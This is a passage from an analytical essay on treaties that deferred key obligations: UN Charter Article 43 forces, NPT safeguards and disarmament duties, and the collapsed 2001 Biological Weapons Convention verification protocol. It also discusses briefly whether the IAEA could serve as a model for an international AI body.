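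The permanent members next disagreed about where contingents could be stationed. China, Britain and the United States would have let each member keep its contingent anywhere it had a legal right to be. The Soviet text confined contingents to their members' own territory, which would have excluded troops at American, British and French posts overseas. It made an exception for occupied enemy countries, where the Soviet Union had large forces. France complained that the Soviet proposal suited a state whose territory was all in one piece and ignored the scattered French Union.

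The argument over withdrawal was about what would happen if the five powers disagreed again. Under the Soviet text, troops would go home within 30 to 90 days of finishing their task unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could have forced them to leave by vetoing an extension. The other four wanted the Council to set the date in each case, so any permanent member could have vetoed a date and the troops might have stayed. The Soviet Union usually lost votes in the Council, so it preferred a fixed limit that would apply without a vote.

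The Soviet Union opposed the other four permanent members on 11 of the 16 disputed articles. On two more, there were three competing versions, and no other member supported the Soviet one. If a majority could have decided, the Council might have finished most of the principles in the summer of 1947. On the other three articles, the members divided differently. France and China wanted members to be able to recall their troops in a national emergency, including an attempt by a faction to seize power. This mattered to the Chinese government, which was fighting a civil war. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all rejected the proposal as unnecessary or as a loophole.

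But majority voting was not an option in 1945. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, traces the veto to both Washington and Moscow. Stalin said publicly in 1944 that the new organization would fail unless the great powers acted unanimously. Secretary of State Cordell Hull told leading senators that the United States wanted the veto for its own benefit. In September 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall offered to give up the veto on the peaceful settlement of disputes and on admitting new members, but not on the use of force.

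### What the Council used instead

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council in a dispute over China's seat, so it could not veto a response. Without special agreements, the Council had no forces to call on and could only recommend that members help South Korea. It asked the United States to name a commander, and sixteen countries sent combat troops.

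That November, in its "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the General Assembly recommended that, until the special agreements were concluded, each member keep some units trained and ready to serve the UN. It also urged the Council to work out measures for applying Article 43 as soon as possible, but the Council never considered the request.

Peacekeeping, which the Charter does not mention, became a more lasting substitute for the Article 43 forces. According to HistoryNet, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld jokingly called it "chapter six and a half", between the chapters on peaceful settlement and force. After the Suez war in 1956, the Assembly sent a lightly armed force to Egypt with Egypt's consent, and in 1960 the Council sent a much larger one to the Congo. Governments could withdraw the troops they had lent.

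The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for some of these operations, and the Assembly asked the ICJ whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization" that all members had to share. One objection was that the Charter left military operations to the Council, which was supposed to obtain troops through Article 43 agreements that would also have settled who paid. On this view, operations without such agreements fell outside the regular budget.

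In its *Certain Expenses* opinion of July 1962, the Court rejected this argument by nine votes to five. It reasoned that the Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, so the Assembly may also recommend peace operations. Only the Council may order coercive action, but neither force was taking enforcement action against a state. The Court also held that Article 43 did not cover every use of soldiers, since the Council could act under other articles and "police a situation" without enforcement. It added that the Charter had not left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation" when the agreements had not been concluded.

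The International Court of Justice's 1962 Certain Expenses opinion removed a legal reason for concluding Article 43 agreements, but it did not let the Security Council order members to supply troops. Lawyers generally hold that such an order still requires a special agreement, which is why the Council authorizes states to use force instead of ordering them to. The opinion also did not end the dispute over peacekeeping costs. It was only advisory, and the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. The General Assembly avoided formal votes for most of its 1964–65 session so that it would not have to decide whether members in arrears had lost their right to vote. The United States then dropped its demand that they lose it.

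Authorization became the usual method for large wars and interventions. In Resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council allowed states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" against Iraq if it did not withdraw by 15 January 1991. The Council asked these states only to keep it informed, and the United States led the coalition, chose the strategy and commanded most of the troops.

Standby pledges have been the weakest substitute for Article 43 agreements. In the 1990s the UN began to register units that governments said they might provide, but each government kept the right to refuse. When the Council decided to enlarge its force in Rwanda in May 1994, during the genocide, none of the 19 governments that had made such pledges agreed to send troops.

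### Whether the Cold War would have sunk any design

The simplest explanation for the failure is that no wording could have survived the break between Washington and Moscow. President Harry Truman promised aid to Greece and Turkey against communism in March 1947, while the officers were finishing their report, and Marshall offered Europe economic aid in June, while the Council was debating it. Gladwyn Jebb, a British diplomat who helped plan the UN, said of international bodies in general that until the great powers agree on essentials, "no international machine however perfect will ever work", a remark van der Merwe and Hadshar quote in a research note on the making of the Charter.

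On this view, a deadline or a model text would not have helped, because the Soviet Union would have missed the deadline or refused the text. But much of the distrust predated the Cold War. Geib finds it in the wartime planning, when Stalin was already protecting Soviet sovereignty against an organization in which the United States could count on friendly votes. The Americans also had doubts. Ridgway warned that a Russian commander might waste American lives, but the objection to tying up troops the country might need elsewhere would have applied whoever was in command.

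In August 1990, as the Cold War was ending, the Council asked the navies enforcing sanctions on Iraq to coordinate through the Military Staff Committee where appropriate. Hill reports that the five permanent members held two or three informal meetings at the French mission and decided not to activate the committee formally. Resolution 678 did not mention it.

Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali then tried to revive Article 43 in his June 1992 report *An Agenda for Peace*. He argued that the old political obstacles should no longer prevail and recommended that the Council open negotiations, with support from the Military Staff Committee. The General Assembly's special committee on peacekeeping endorsed the idea. But the Council held no formal meetings on the special agreements between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s, according to a later volume of the United Nations record of practice.

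Boutros-Ghali had also proposed a smaller step, "peace enforcement units" of volunteers who would be on call to restore broken ceasefires. Some delegations feared that the units would have to take sides, and others doubted that governments would hold troops on call at all. Durch (1993), in *The United Nations and Collective Security in the 21st Century*, saw little chance of creating international forces and better prospects for improving multinational operations. In 1994, a few months after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, the Clinton administration ruled out earmarking particular American units for the UN.

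The Cold War is probably enough to explain the deadlock of 1947 and 1948, but it doesn't explain why nobody reopened the talks when relations between the major powers were better than they had been since 1945. By 1992, reluctance to commit troops in advance was enough to prevent an agreement, even without Soviet objections. The 1992 case is an imperfect test of the original design, however, because the Council by then had alternatives it had lacked in 1947.

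### Whether the substitutes removed the pressure to finish

Forces raised without Article 43 agreements cannot have caused the original failure to conclude those agreements, since the Military Staff Committee had given up two years before the Korean War. They probably did help prevent a revival. According to HistoryNet, the UN had 11,500 soldiers and police in the field in January 1992 and 44,000 by the end of May. The UN had therefore almost quadrupled its forces without a special agreement in the months just before Boutros-Ghali asked for such agreements.

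The substitutes also suited the five permanent members, whose consent the agreements needed. Each could join a coalition when it had an interest in the outcome, keep command of its own soldiers and stay out of everything else. Under a special agreement, it would have had to hold troops ready for crises it had not chosen, although it could still have vetoed their use. Most of the calls to apply Article 43 came from other countries, including Italy, Tanzania and Cyprus. In the 1990s Singapore proposed that permanent members be prepared to put their forces at the UN's disposal, but none of these countries could open the negotiations.

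Without the substitutes, a major crisis might have forced the five permanent members to resume negotiations. Korea was such a crisis, but the Council responded by other means while one of the five was absent. Rwanda seems less likely to have forced new talks, since no permanent member was willing to commit large forces there in time.

Peacekeeping and authorized coalitions have only partly replaced the forces promised under Article 43. They have put far more soldiers into the field than military officers planned for in 1947, but only when governments wanted to send them. The Charter's drafters had meant governments to commit forces in advance.

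In 1997 the Council deleted the special agreements from the list of matters before it, but the Military Staff Committee continued to meet every two weeks. *The UN Military Staff Committee*, a book on the committee's history, argues for giving the Council a military advisory body with real influence.

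## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection agreements reached, disarmament treaty not

The NPT contains two promises of later agreements. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons promised to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, so that inspectors could check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. All but one of those states have now done so, many decades late. Under Article VI, every party promised to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, but the states with nuclear weapons have never concluded a disarmament treaty. The same governments made both promises in the same text, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing two separate treaties.

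The NPT opened for signature in July 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. The other parties give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

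### The wording of the two articles

Article III sets a timetable for safeguards agreements. Talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the day of joining for states that joined later. The agreement had to be in force within 18 months of the start of talks. For the original parties, the final deadline was 1 March 1972.

Article VI, a single sentence, commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline and names no forum or convener for the talks.

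The vagueness of the treaty's disarmament article was deliberate. The drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 had no disarmament article. Mexico proposed one that listed the treaties to be negotiated, including a ban on all nuclear tests and the elimination of stockpiles. The two superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate but refused the list.

### How Article III was carried out

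The inspecting body, the IAEA, already existed. Its founding statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), had been in force since July 1957. According to NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks, safeguards such as inspections began in the 1950s as a condition of supply deals, including those under Atoms for Peace, the American program for sharing civil nuclear technology.

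By 1968 the agency had a full set of procedures, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Inspectors could audit records and check material, but they could not operate a plant or direct its staff. The agency could ask only for the minimum information it needed, and its employees had to protect commercial secrets. These rules mostly applied to particular reactors and shipments, so a country could have some plants under inspection and others not.

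The NPT required inspection of all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so the IAEA needed a new model agreement. In April 1970 its Board of Governors set up a committee, open to every member, to write one. About 50 governments took part, and they finished in March 1971. The model agreement, INFCIRC/153, gave every state the same terms. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency, which verifies them with its own measurements, seals and cameras. The purpose is to detect in time the diversion of enough material for a bomb.

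The committee left the procedures for each plant to "subsidiary arrangements", which the agency and the state were to try to finish within 90 days. But by then the main agreement was already in force, and only the two of them had to settle those procedures.

Trade gave governments a reason to sign inspection agreements. Article III also bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. The main exporters agreed on a common list of controlled goods in 1974, and in 1992 a wider group of suppliers made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material a condition of major sales. A government that wanted to buy a power reactor therefore had to accept inspections. Governments with no nuclear plans lost nothing by waiting, and many delayed signing.

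### Late by six months or by half a century

Most of the original parties missed the March 1972 deadline. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) gives the date each agreement took effect. Of the first eight states in its alphabetical list, Albania and Argentina had agreements before they joined the NPT. Of the other six, only Armenia was on time. Eight states are too few to estimate a rate for all members, but the list shows that lateness was common.

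In the table, the due date assumes that talks began on the last day the treaty allowed.

| State | Joined the NPT | Agreement due | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | October 1969 | March 1972 | February 1972 | On time |
| Afghanistan | February 1970 | March 1972 | February 1978 | 6 years late |
| Somalia | March 1970 | March 1972 | April 2026 | 54 years late |
| Guinea-Bissau | August 1976 | February 1978 | June 2022 | 44 years late |
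| Equatorial Guinea | November 1984 | May 1986 | Not in force | 40 years overdue |
| North Korea | December 1985 | June 1987 | April 1992 | Nearly 5 years late |
| Armenia | July 1993 | January 1995 | May 1994 | On time |
| Andorra | June 1996 | December 1997 | October 2010 | Nearly 13 years late |

The longest serious negotiation was with the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), which had been inspecting its members' plants since about 1960. Its five non-nuclear members, including West Germany and Italy, did not want a second set of inspectors repeating the work, and they refused to ratify the NPT until they had acceptable terms. Talks began in November 1971, and the parties signed an agreement in April 1973. The five countries ratified the NPT in May 1975, and the agreement took effect in February 1977. It lets the IAEA rely on EURATOM's inspections but also make independent checks.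 Japan, which wanted terms as good as Europe's, ratified in June 1976, and its own agreement took effect 18 months later.

Most of the very late states had little or no nuclear material. The agency devised a small quantities protocol for them, which suspended most inspection procedures. This made signing easy but left the agency knowing very little. Under the original version, a state did not have to submit an initial report on its material. The Board tightened the text in 2005. Thirteen states still had the old version in mid-2025, and the agency can no longer draw any conclusion about them, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

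In June 2025 three non-nuclear parties still had no safeguards agreement in force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. Somalia's took effect 18 days after signature, according to the IAEA's record, so paperwork had not caused the delay. Only Equatorial Guinea's agreement is still not in force, though the IAEA Board has approved it.

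Guinea-Bissau signed its inspection agreement in 2013 but brought it into force only in 2022, after joining the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which sets its own 18-month deadline. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *States Parties* records that the country met that deadline more than a year early. The new deadline may have helped, although renewed diplomatic attention could have had the same effect.

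North Korea's delay did more harm. The IAEA first sent it the wrong form, which gave the government extra time. North Korea then delayed its inspection agreement until 1992 while it separated plutonium from reactor fuel. When inspectors arrived, their measurements did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made.

### What the model agreement missed in Iraq

Iraq met the deadline with a day to spare but later ran a secret weapons program. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear center at Tuwaitha about twice a year and checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on enriching uranium for a bomb, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. The inspectors learned the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

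The agency had the legal right to verify that all of Iraq's material was under safeguards, but its routine access was limited to agreed points in declared plants. It could request a special inspection elsewhere but had never used that power to look for a hidden site. Iraq also planned to exploit the inspection schedule. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to take highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and make a weapon before inspectors noticed.

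In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to close the gap. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

The NPT does not oblige anyone to accept the protocol. Australia brought the first one into force in December 1997. By June 2025, 144 states had one and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Guinea and Somalia have since added theirs. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria do not have one, and Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. Without a protocol, the agency can vouch only for what a state has declared. With one in force, it can eventually reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material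 is in peaceful use. According to the European Union's statement, 75 countries have that finding and another 63 are still being evaluated.

Inspections can stop even when a safeguards agreement is in force. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA still had no access to those sites, and its director general told the Board that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since the attacks. The agency had stopped all field inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of renewed fighting, and had since resumed only one, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA 2026).

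### Article VI before the judges

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. In the Court's advisory opinion of July 1996, which it later cited in Bolivia's case, the judges were divided on that question but agreed unanimously that states must bring disarmament talks to a conclusion.

The nuclear-weapon states follow the literal text of Article VI, which refers only to pursuing negotiations. The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons is not binding, and the judges set no timetable.

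The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment in April 2014 by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the other six did not consent to be sued. India and Pakistan are not parties to the NPT, so the Marshall Islands argued that the duty to negotiate had also become part of customary law, which binds all states.

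In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without considering whether anyone had broken the duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the three governments could not have known that it was accusing them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case and the president's casting vote decided it, so different judges could have gone on to consider the merits.

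### The arms treaties that were reached

The United States and the Soviet Union announced talks on limiting missiles on 1 July 1968, the day the NPT opened for signature. They capped their launchers in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of shorter-range missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, cut their long-range forces. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the treaty allowed short-notice inspections and stationed foreign inspectors around the clock at certain facilities. START I's planned successor, START II, never entered into force, but a brief treaty signed in 2002 and New START, signed in 2010, did.

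World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Such cuts were a large part of Article VI's purpose, and the preamble to New START refers to the article. But Washington and Moscow probably acted mainly because each wanted limits on the other's weapons. Their treaties left out Britain, France and China and never aimed at elimination. The treaties substitute for part of what Article VI promised, much as peacekeeping does for Article 43 of the UN Charter. Limits on nuclear tests, which Article VI's supporters also wanted, were pursued separately.

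Most of the US-Russian arms control that substituted for a disarmament treaty has since ended. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. No successor was ready, and New START had no provision for keeping its limits in force until a new treaty took effect. That left no treaty restricting the size of either country's arsenal.

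At the NPT's review conference in New York that spring, Russia and China complained that the United States had not accepted a Russian offer to respect the limits for one more year. The United States said it had proposed multilateral arms control talks and criticized China's buildup. China's delegate replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

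### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties hold a review conference about every five years and adopt its conclusions by consensus. In 2026 they failed to agree for the third time running. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, not disarmament. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, Iran refused, and the conference president did not put the draft to a decision. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue.

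Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, although they disagreed on much else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments under Article VI from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists references that had been dropped or weakened by the final version, including those to a New START successor, no first use of nuclear weapons and a halt in producing bomb material. Negotiators also deleted the first draft's reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. The final text called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks, but it would not have required anyone to open negotiations even if every government had accepted it.

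Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked a separate decision on improving the review process. The next conference is in 2031.

The non-nuclear states had more leverage in 1995, when the NPT's original 25-year term ended. They could have made renewal depend on progress towards disarmament, or renewed the treaty for fixed periods. Instead, they extended it indefinitely in return for political commitments, and later conferences added more. The 2026 drafters removed a reminder that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

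Article VI's promise of a disarmament treaty now shows the signs of permanent deferral, with no mandate, no draft and no scheduled meeting. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is in force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Did Article III work only because it bound the weak?

A skeptic could attribute the whole contrast to power rather than to deadlines or model texts, since the great powers could make weaker countries accept inspectors but nobody could make the great powers disarm. The treaty gives this view some support, because it does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA. They have concluded voluntary ones, under which they choose which plants to offer and the agency inspects only some of those.

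Weakness does not explain why non-nuclear states complied with the treaty's inspection requirement. These states included West Germany, Japan and Italy, which had the industry to build bombs and a commercial interest in avoiding inspection, and they bargained hard. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civil plants to the IAEA, partly to assure German and Japanese companies that they would not be at a disadvantage. The states that took longest to comply were among the poorest and least powerful in the world. Somalia, for example, had not concluded its agreement when West Germany did.

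Strong states have also accepted inspection when it was mutual, as the START treaties show.

The objection is more convincing if it is about how much each article demanded of governments. Article III asked governments to prove that they were keeping a promise they had already made, while Article VI asked others to give up weapons they relied on for their security. This difference also shaped the drafting. The superpowers accepted a timetable for other countries' inspections but refused a list of treaties for themselves, so Article VI is vague partly because they were reluctant to commit. An 18-month deadline in that article would probably have kept them out of the NPT.

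Some of the contrast still seems to come from design. Under Article III, each state could reach its own agreement with the IAEA, so one state's refusal did not delay another's agreement. However, every special agreement to supply forces to the Security Council under Article 43 needed the consent of all five permanent members. Disarmament has a similar problem. China wants the largest arsenals cut first, and the United States wants China included, so each government can wait for another.

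The Additional Protocol provides a second test that largely removes the question of power, because the same inspectors offered it to the same states from a common text. Almost all non-nuclear parties now have the compulsory safeguards agreement. The protocol was optional, and after 28 years about a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements still lacked it, including several with substantial nuclear programs. The comparison isn't exact, since the protocol is more intrusive and much newer, but it suggests that the legal duty, and the trade conditions attached to it, made a difference.

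### The IAEA as a precedent for AI

People who want an international AI body often cite the IAEA, as Singapore's foreign minister did in September 2026. It is an encouraging example in some ways. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained almost 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Wasil and colleagues point to the agency's 35-member Board, which reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and to the help it gives members with peaceful uses of that technology. Both gave governments reasons to take part.

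Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, is more cautious. Governments founded the IAEA after the atomic bombings of 1945 had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The agency also cannot punish violators. It reports violations to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. Wasil's example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

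The IAEA had existed for almost 13 years when the NPT entered into force, and it had learned to inspect by checking goods that exporters supplied on condition of inspection. An AI body would start without such experience unless governments made inspection a condition of supplying something they already trade, such as advanced chips.

The largest difference is who would be inspected. The countries with the most dangerous nuclear programs were exempt from compulsory safeguards, and their consent to the NPT depended on that exemption. Since most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, an AI agency that divided duties as the IAEA does would send its inspectors mostly to other countries.

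## The Biological Weapons Convention: a verification protocol rejected in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, has no inspection agency, whereas the NPT's parties could assign inspections to one that already existed. The BWC does not require any of its nearly 190 members to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Its members spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol that would have changed this. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and governments have not negotiated another.

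### What the treaty bans

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up the means of delivering them as weapons. The purpose determines whether the material is allowed, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Because the ban is based on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But this also makes violations hard to prove, because an inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

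A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may investigate, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Governments have rarely used either article. Cuba called a consultative meeting in 1997 after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the meeting reached no firm conclusion. Russia lodged the first formal complaint with the Council in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

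### Why the drafters left out inspection

In the late 1960s Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks that also covered chemical weapons had stalled. Its draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped that provision in 1971 and kept only a provision for complaints to the Security Council.

President Richard Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969. His administration saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, so it could accept a ban it had no means of checking. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. There was also no declared stockpile to inspect except the American one, which the United States had already promised to get rid of (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*).

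The convention also does not commit its members to a later verification agreement. Its one clause about future arms negotiations, Article IX, commits them to keep working on a ban on chemical weapons.

The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost from the start. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of drug institutes and factories that developed germ weapons. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the treaty gave no one the right to inspect the site.

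The program came to light mainly because a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four of the network's institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Supporters of inspection can point out that no inspector had a right of entry for 16 years, while opponents can point out that a defector had already told the experts where to look when they did get in.

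### Six and a half years of talks

Members first tried reporting to one another, agreeing in 1986 to exchange information each year on high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They added more topics in 1991, but many governments never sent a report.

Member states then asked scientists whether verification was technically possible. The expert group, VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to stationing inspectors at plants. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, notes that the discovery of secret programs in member states added to the pressure to act.

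In September 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to every member. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2025) quotes part of its mandate, which was to make the convention more effective and improve its implementation. The group was to consider "possible verification measures" for a legally binding text, but no member promised to accept any. About 55 states took part. By early 2001 their draft ran to 343 pages, many of them full of competing wording in brackets, and on 30 March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, released a 210-page compromise.

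Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes how the protocol would have worked. Every year, governments would declare their maximum-containment laboratories, their biodefense programs and certain other sites above a set size, such as vaccine plants. An organization of about 250 people would check the declarations by making at most 120 visits a year worldwide, most of them random. The host would get 14 days' notice, receive at most four visitors and operate the cameras itself. Some drug factories would be exempt for at least the first few years.

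A member with a serious suspicion could ask for an investigation, but inspectors could enter a suspect facility only if a majority of the organization's 51-member council voted for it. The government would have to admit them within 108 hours of being notified, but it would have the final say over what they saw and could refuse to let them take samples. If a member claimed that someone had attacked it with germ weapons, an investigation on its territory would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it.

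### The American refusal

On 25 July 2001, two days into the last session planned before a November deadline, the United States announced that it could not support the draft verification protocol "even with changes". Over 50 delegations had just endorsed the draft as the basis for a decision. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, record that few governments had expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well as the draft.

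Mahley, the chief American negotiator, explained the rejection in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). His main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. He said the United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to germ weapons, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare an almost random selection of such facilities, inspectors would visit a random sample of those declared, and most visits would go to countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced complete or accurate information.

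Mahley's other main objection was that visits could expose secrets. A visitor who saw the capacity of a drug plant could estimate its market and profits, and the layout could reveal how the company kept its costs down. The United States also had the largest declared biodefense program, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Mahley also complained that some governments wanted to use the protocol to end export controls on biological equipment.

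The draft's supporters replied that the United States was comparing it with a perfect system. Pearson and colleagues, three British academics who had followed the talks closely and championed the protocol, compared it with the convention alone, under which declarations were patchy and no visits were allowed. They also disputed the numbers. Governments would have to declare only the most relevant sites, which surveys had put at 30 to 50 in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries combined. If governments declared 2,500 sites worldwide, random visits would reach 3.6 percent of them a year. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Mahley cited as a system that worked, planned in 2000 to visit 8 percent of one class of chemical plant and 0.1 percent of the largest class.

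Pearson and colleagues' stronger criticism was that the United States had been inconsistent. In 1994 Mahley himself had told the special conference that the measures should be mandatory and include visits to facilities. American negotiators later persuaded the others to exempt smaller biodefense sites and many factories, and the United States then objected that cheats could hide in places governments did not have to declare.

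On detection, though, the Americans had the stronger argument. A government could sterilize a fermenter in four and a half days, and if it could refuse samples, it could probably get through an investigation. Supporters answered that a cheating government would still have to keep its declarations, purchases and staff records consistent for years, and could never be sure that they were. Their argument was that the protocol would make cheating riskier, which is less than most people mean by verification. According to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), James Leonard, who had led the American delegation when the convention was negotiated, accepted that the draft was imperfect but told Congress that completing it would make the country safer.

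The protocol might still have failed if the United States had accepted it. Endorsing a text as a basis for decisions is easier than signing it, and the governments that wanted to end export controls had not dropped that demand. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion about the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, publicly contradicted him and said that administration would have embraced the protocol.

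The draft protocol would have entered into force once 65 states from a spread of regions had ratified it. No particular country had to be among them, so the United States could have stayed out without stopping the others. But the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, and most delegations did not want to continue without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry and would have paid the largest share of the costs. The session ended on 18 August without even an agreed report, because delegates could not settle whether to blame the United States.

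At the members' review conference that November, weeks after anthrax mailings that killed five Americans, Under Secretary of State John Bolton said that the protocol would have given cheats a "safe harbor" and named countries that Washington suspected of breaking the convention. At a press conference afterwards, a journalist asked repeatedly whether the United States would use the convention's own procedures against them and got no answer, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002). On 7 December, the conference adjourned for a year (Pearson and Sims, 2002, *Return to Geneva*). When members came back, they agreed only to hold annual meetings on topics such as laboratory security.

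### Enough access to catch a cheat

The quarrel over secrets came from a problem that any inspection system faces. Inspectors need to see enough to tell a violation from permitted work, and whatever lets them do that may also be what the host has good reason to hide. (Political scientists have since modeled this trade-off formally.)

Nuclear inspectors can often avoid learning trade secrets because they weigh and count material. In biology, the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. To tell which, an inspector may need to know the strain, the growth recipe, the yield and the customer, which is most of what a drug company's competitors would want to know. AI developers could similarly object that inspections would expose their models and training methods.

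Under a 1992 agreement, American and British teams had already visited Russian laboratories, and Russian teams had visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement gradually ended. The American drug industry later opposed routine visits under the protocol.

Biodefense is even harder to verify, because the work a country wants to keep secret can be the same work that looks like a violation. In September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Officials said the work was defensive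 and legal, but the United States would have wanted to know if another country had secretly done the same. An inspector could have learned from the American work where the country's defenses were weak, and a hostile government could have presented the same findings as evidence of a weapons program.

*The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001), a journal on chemical and biological arms control, argued that the American worry was a reason to support the protocol, because if even light visits could expose American biodefense work, they would also make a cheat less confident of keeping its work hidden. This is a good reply, but it doesn't quite answer Mahley, since an honest company keeps its secrets in the plant it declares and a cheat can keep its weapons work somewhere else.

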